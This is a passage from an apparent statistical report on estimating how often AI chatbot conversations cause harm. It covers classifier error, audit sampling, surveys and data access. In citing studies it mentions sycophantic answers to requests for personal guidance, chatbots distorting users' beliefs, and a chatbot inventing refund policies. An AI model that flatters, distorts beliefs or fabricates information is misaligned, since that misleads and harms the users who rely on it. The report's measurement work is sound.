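| Anthropic | Sycophantic answer to a request for personal guidance | About 0.5% of conversations, after filtering for unique users |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of users and others are shares of conversations. Suppose 900 people have one conversation a week and 100 people have 21 each. The heavy users are 10% of the people but have 70% of the conversations, so a random sample of conversations is a size-biased sample of users. If ten of the heavy users each have one harmful conversation that week, the harm rate is 1% of users but only 0.33% of conversations. Keeping only one sampled conversation per user reduces the size bias but does not remove it, because heavy users were more likely to be sampled.

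A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly one. The share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people did so every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

### Risky conversations and the harm that follows

Srivastava and Sah calculate expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. Studies of chatbot conversations mostly measure the first of these factors. The harm rate would be about 8 per million conversations if harm followed 1% of the conversations with severe reality distortion potential, and about 150 per million if it followed 20%.

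Sharma and colleagues also searched the conversations for signs of what users did afterward. In 0.048% of all conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship because of a supposed conspiracy. In another 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), they found signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had written, and regretted it. The 0.048% includes conversations rated only "moderate", so dividing it by the 0.076% rated severe does not give the share of severe cases that led to action.

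The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never come back to say so. They found no case of a user adopting a moral judgement from Claude that conflicted with the user's own values. Finding none in 1.5 million conversations would normally put the upper limit on the rate at 2 per million. But the researchers had no confirmed example on which to test the classifier, so it may be unable to recognise such cases.

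### How classifier errors distort a rate

When harm is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 1,000,000 conversations, it flags 800 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. It therefore flags 0.18% of all conversations, almost twice the true rate of harm, and 56% of its flags are wrong.

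If the analyst knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered. Let q be the flagged share, s the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. If p is the true rate, then q = ps + (1 − p)f, and so

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Here this gives (0.18% − 0.1%)/(80% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on f.

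| Assumed s | Assumed f | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.22% |
| 80% | 0.2% | −0.03% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.13% |

Misjudging the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while misjudging the share of cases caught by 20 points changes it much less.

False alarms also make improvement look smaller than it is. If the true rate halved to 0.05% and the classifier stayed the same, the flagged share would fall only from 0.18% to 0.14%. The distortion is larger when a company counts users instead of messages, because each user sends many messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then each week it will wrongly flag about one in 1,000 of the people who send 100 messages a week.

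To measure the classifier's false positive rate, f, to within 0.02 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 96,000 harmless conversations. A random sample of that size would let them estimate the harm rate without a classifier. Checking a sample of the flagged conversations takes less reading. If reviewers read 500 of them and find that 44% are harmful, they can estimate the rate of harmful flagged conversations to within about 10% of its value. They still need to estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier misses, which requires a large sample because only one unflagged conversation in 5,000 is harmful in this example.

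The published studies have not measured these errors precisely enough. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with a human's for 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly on 74% of ratings and were within one level on 96%, so a conversation wrongly rated "severe" was probably at least "moderate". But a classifier that made no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 6%. Since only about 7% of all conversations reached this classifier, that rate would wrongly flag 0.4% of the total, almost six times the reported 0.076%. The first step also caused some undercounting, because it wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

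The researchers tested the classifiers that detect resulting harm on only a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections. This is somewhat reassuring, but the detections make up only 0.048% of the sample, or about 720 conversations. The researchers analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of those would produce 720 false positives. The figure is therefore a lower bound only if the classifier produces more false negatives than false positives.

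Privacy rules make better checks difficult. The 50 conversations came from users who had shared them with Anthropic by rating Claude's answers. People who leave ratings may talk to Claude differently from other users, so error rates measured on their conversations may not apply to the random sample.

Human reviewers make errors too. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's answers to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

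A forecast that matches later measurements does not rule out classifier error either. To predict how often a new model will misbehave, OpenAI has begun taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write another. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI then repeats the measurement on real traffic after release, using the same tools. If those tools wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless answers both times, the forecast and the later measurement can match even though both are too high.

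### Combining reports with a random audit

A company can count the harms that people report and use a random sample to estimate the rest.

Suppose a company has verified 30 reports of harm, each from a different session, and has another 1,000,000 sessions that nobody reported. Reviewers read 10,000 of these at random and find four harms. Each session they read represents 100, so the estimated total is

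30 + 4 × 100 = 430.

A count of four has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 10.2, so the total could be from roughly 140 to 1,050. This range is wide, but it does not depend on any assumption about who complains. The 30 reports do not need to be representative, because the company counts each of them once and does not use them to infer anything about the other sessions.

The audit also puts the reporting probability at 30/430, or 7%, with a range of about 3% to 21%. If the company believes reporting is stable, it could use this figure to interpret later reports until it can run another audit.

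A classifier can make the audit more precise, while reviewers still decide which sessions are harmful. Suppose 400 of the unreported sessions are harmful, and a classifier flags 5,000 sessions that include 320 of them. Reviewers could read 1,000 of the flagged sessions and 9,000 of the other 995,000. They would find about 64 harms in the flagged sample, each representing five among all flagged sessions, and probably none or one in the unflagged sample. If they found none in the unflagged sample, the estimate would be 30 + 320 = 350, and the upper limit on harms the classifier had missed would be about 330. The total would then lie between roughly 280 and 750, a much narrower range for the same amount of reading.

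The classifier's false alarms don't inflate the estimate, because reviewers check the sessions themselves. But its misses matter, since a single harm found among the 9,000 unflagged sessions would add about 110 to the estimated number of harms. The company therefore cannot skip reviewing those sessions, even though reviewers seldom find harm in them.

### Asking people instead of reading logs

A population survey can cover every product at once, and respondents can report what happened after a conversation ended. Mengesha and colleagues argue that researchers need surveys or company data to study harms that are too private or diffuse for individual reports, and harms common enough to detect in the general population, such as sexual deepfakes.

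So far, the cited surveys mainly measure exposure. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. In an October 2025 survey, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. A survey of US teenagers found that 12% used AI companions for emotional support. None of these figures measures how many people were worse off as a result.

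A survey of a few thousand people is too small to find harms that affect one person in 100,000. But a harm that is rare per conversation can be much more common per person. If one conversation in 100,000 causes harm, about 1% of people who have 1,000 conversations a year will experience it each year.

Even when a survey contacts people at random, they choose whether to answer. Suppose researchers contact 10,000 people, of whom 100 have been harmed. If 60% of the harmed people and 20% of the others reply, the survey puts the rate of harm at 2.9% instead of 1%. If only 10% of the harmed people reply, because they are embarrassed, the survey puts it at 0.5%. The problem is likely to be worse for surveys that pop up inside a product. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a participant in a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards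 and Technology (NIST), who said that people tend to ignore these surveys unless they are unhappy.

People also misremember. Suppose a chatbot harms 1% of people every year, and researchers ask about the past 12 months. If 40% of that year's victims have forgotten, and 20% of the previous year's victims mistakenly think they were harmed in the past 12 months, the survey's estimate is 0.8%. Asking about the past month would reduce forgetting, but the survey would find fewer cases.

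Mistaken reports of harm inflate the estimate, as a classifier's false alarms do. If 0.5% of unharmed people wrongly say that a chatbot harmed them, a survey would measure a true rate of 1% as almost 1.5%, and a true rate of 0.01% as 0.51%. Follow-up interviews with everyone who says yes would remove many of these errors.

### Who can draw the sample

Usually, only the company that runs a chatbot can sample its conversations. The NIST report (NIST AI 800-4) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants described much of the relevant information as proprietary and said that companies have little incentive to report incidents or disclose unfavourable findings. The report collects expert opinion and does not measure how much each obstacle matters.

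In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups were otherwise free to publish findings it disliked. None of the groups set out to measure a harm rate, though the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations.

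The arrangement protected users' privacy but made errors hard to catch, since nobody could read the conversations behind a percentage. Anthropic's teams deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

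A random sample also represents only the conversations it was drawn from. Anthropic left out business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude. If an airline's customer service chatbot ran on Claude, any refund policies it invented would not appear in the sample.

Even a company willing to share everything may not have complete records. Participants in the NIST workshops described logs scattered across different systems, and employees who use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Rao and colleagues also discuss open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. No company has a central log of this use. If open-weight models accounted for 20% of conversations and had a harm rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.1% elsewhere, the overall rate would be 0.18%, and a sample from the large companies would underestimate it by almost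 half.

Much of the harm happens outside the conversation. Reviewers may see that a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a medicine but not whether the user took it. Like complaints from users, a sample of users leaves out victims who never used the product.

Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. A company could follow up with two random samples of users, one whose conversations it had rated risky and one whose conversations it had not. Suppose that a month later 8% of the first group and 5% of the second had suffered a mental health crisis. The chatbot might have caused the difference, but people already close to a crisis would also be more likely to have risky conversations. To separate the two explanations, the company would need to know how the users were doing before they started talking to the chatbot.
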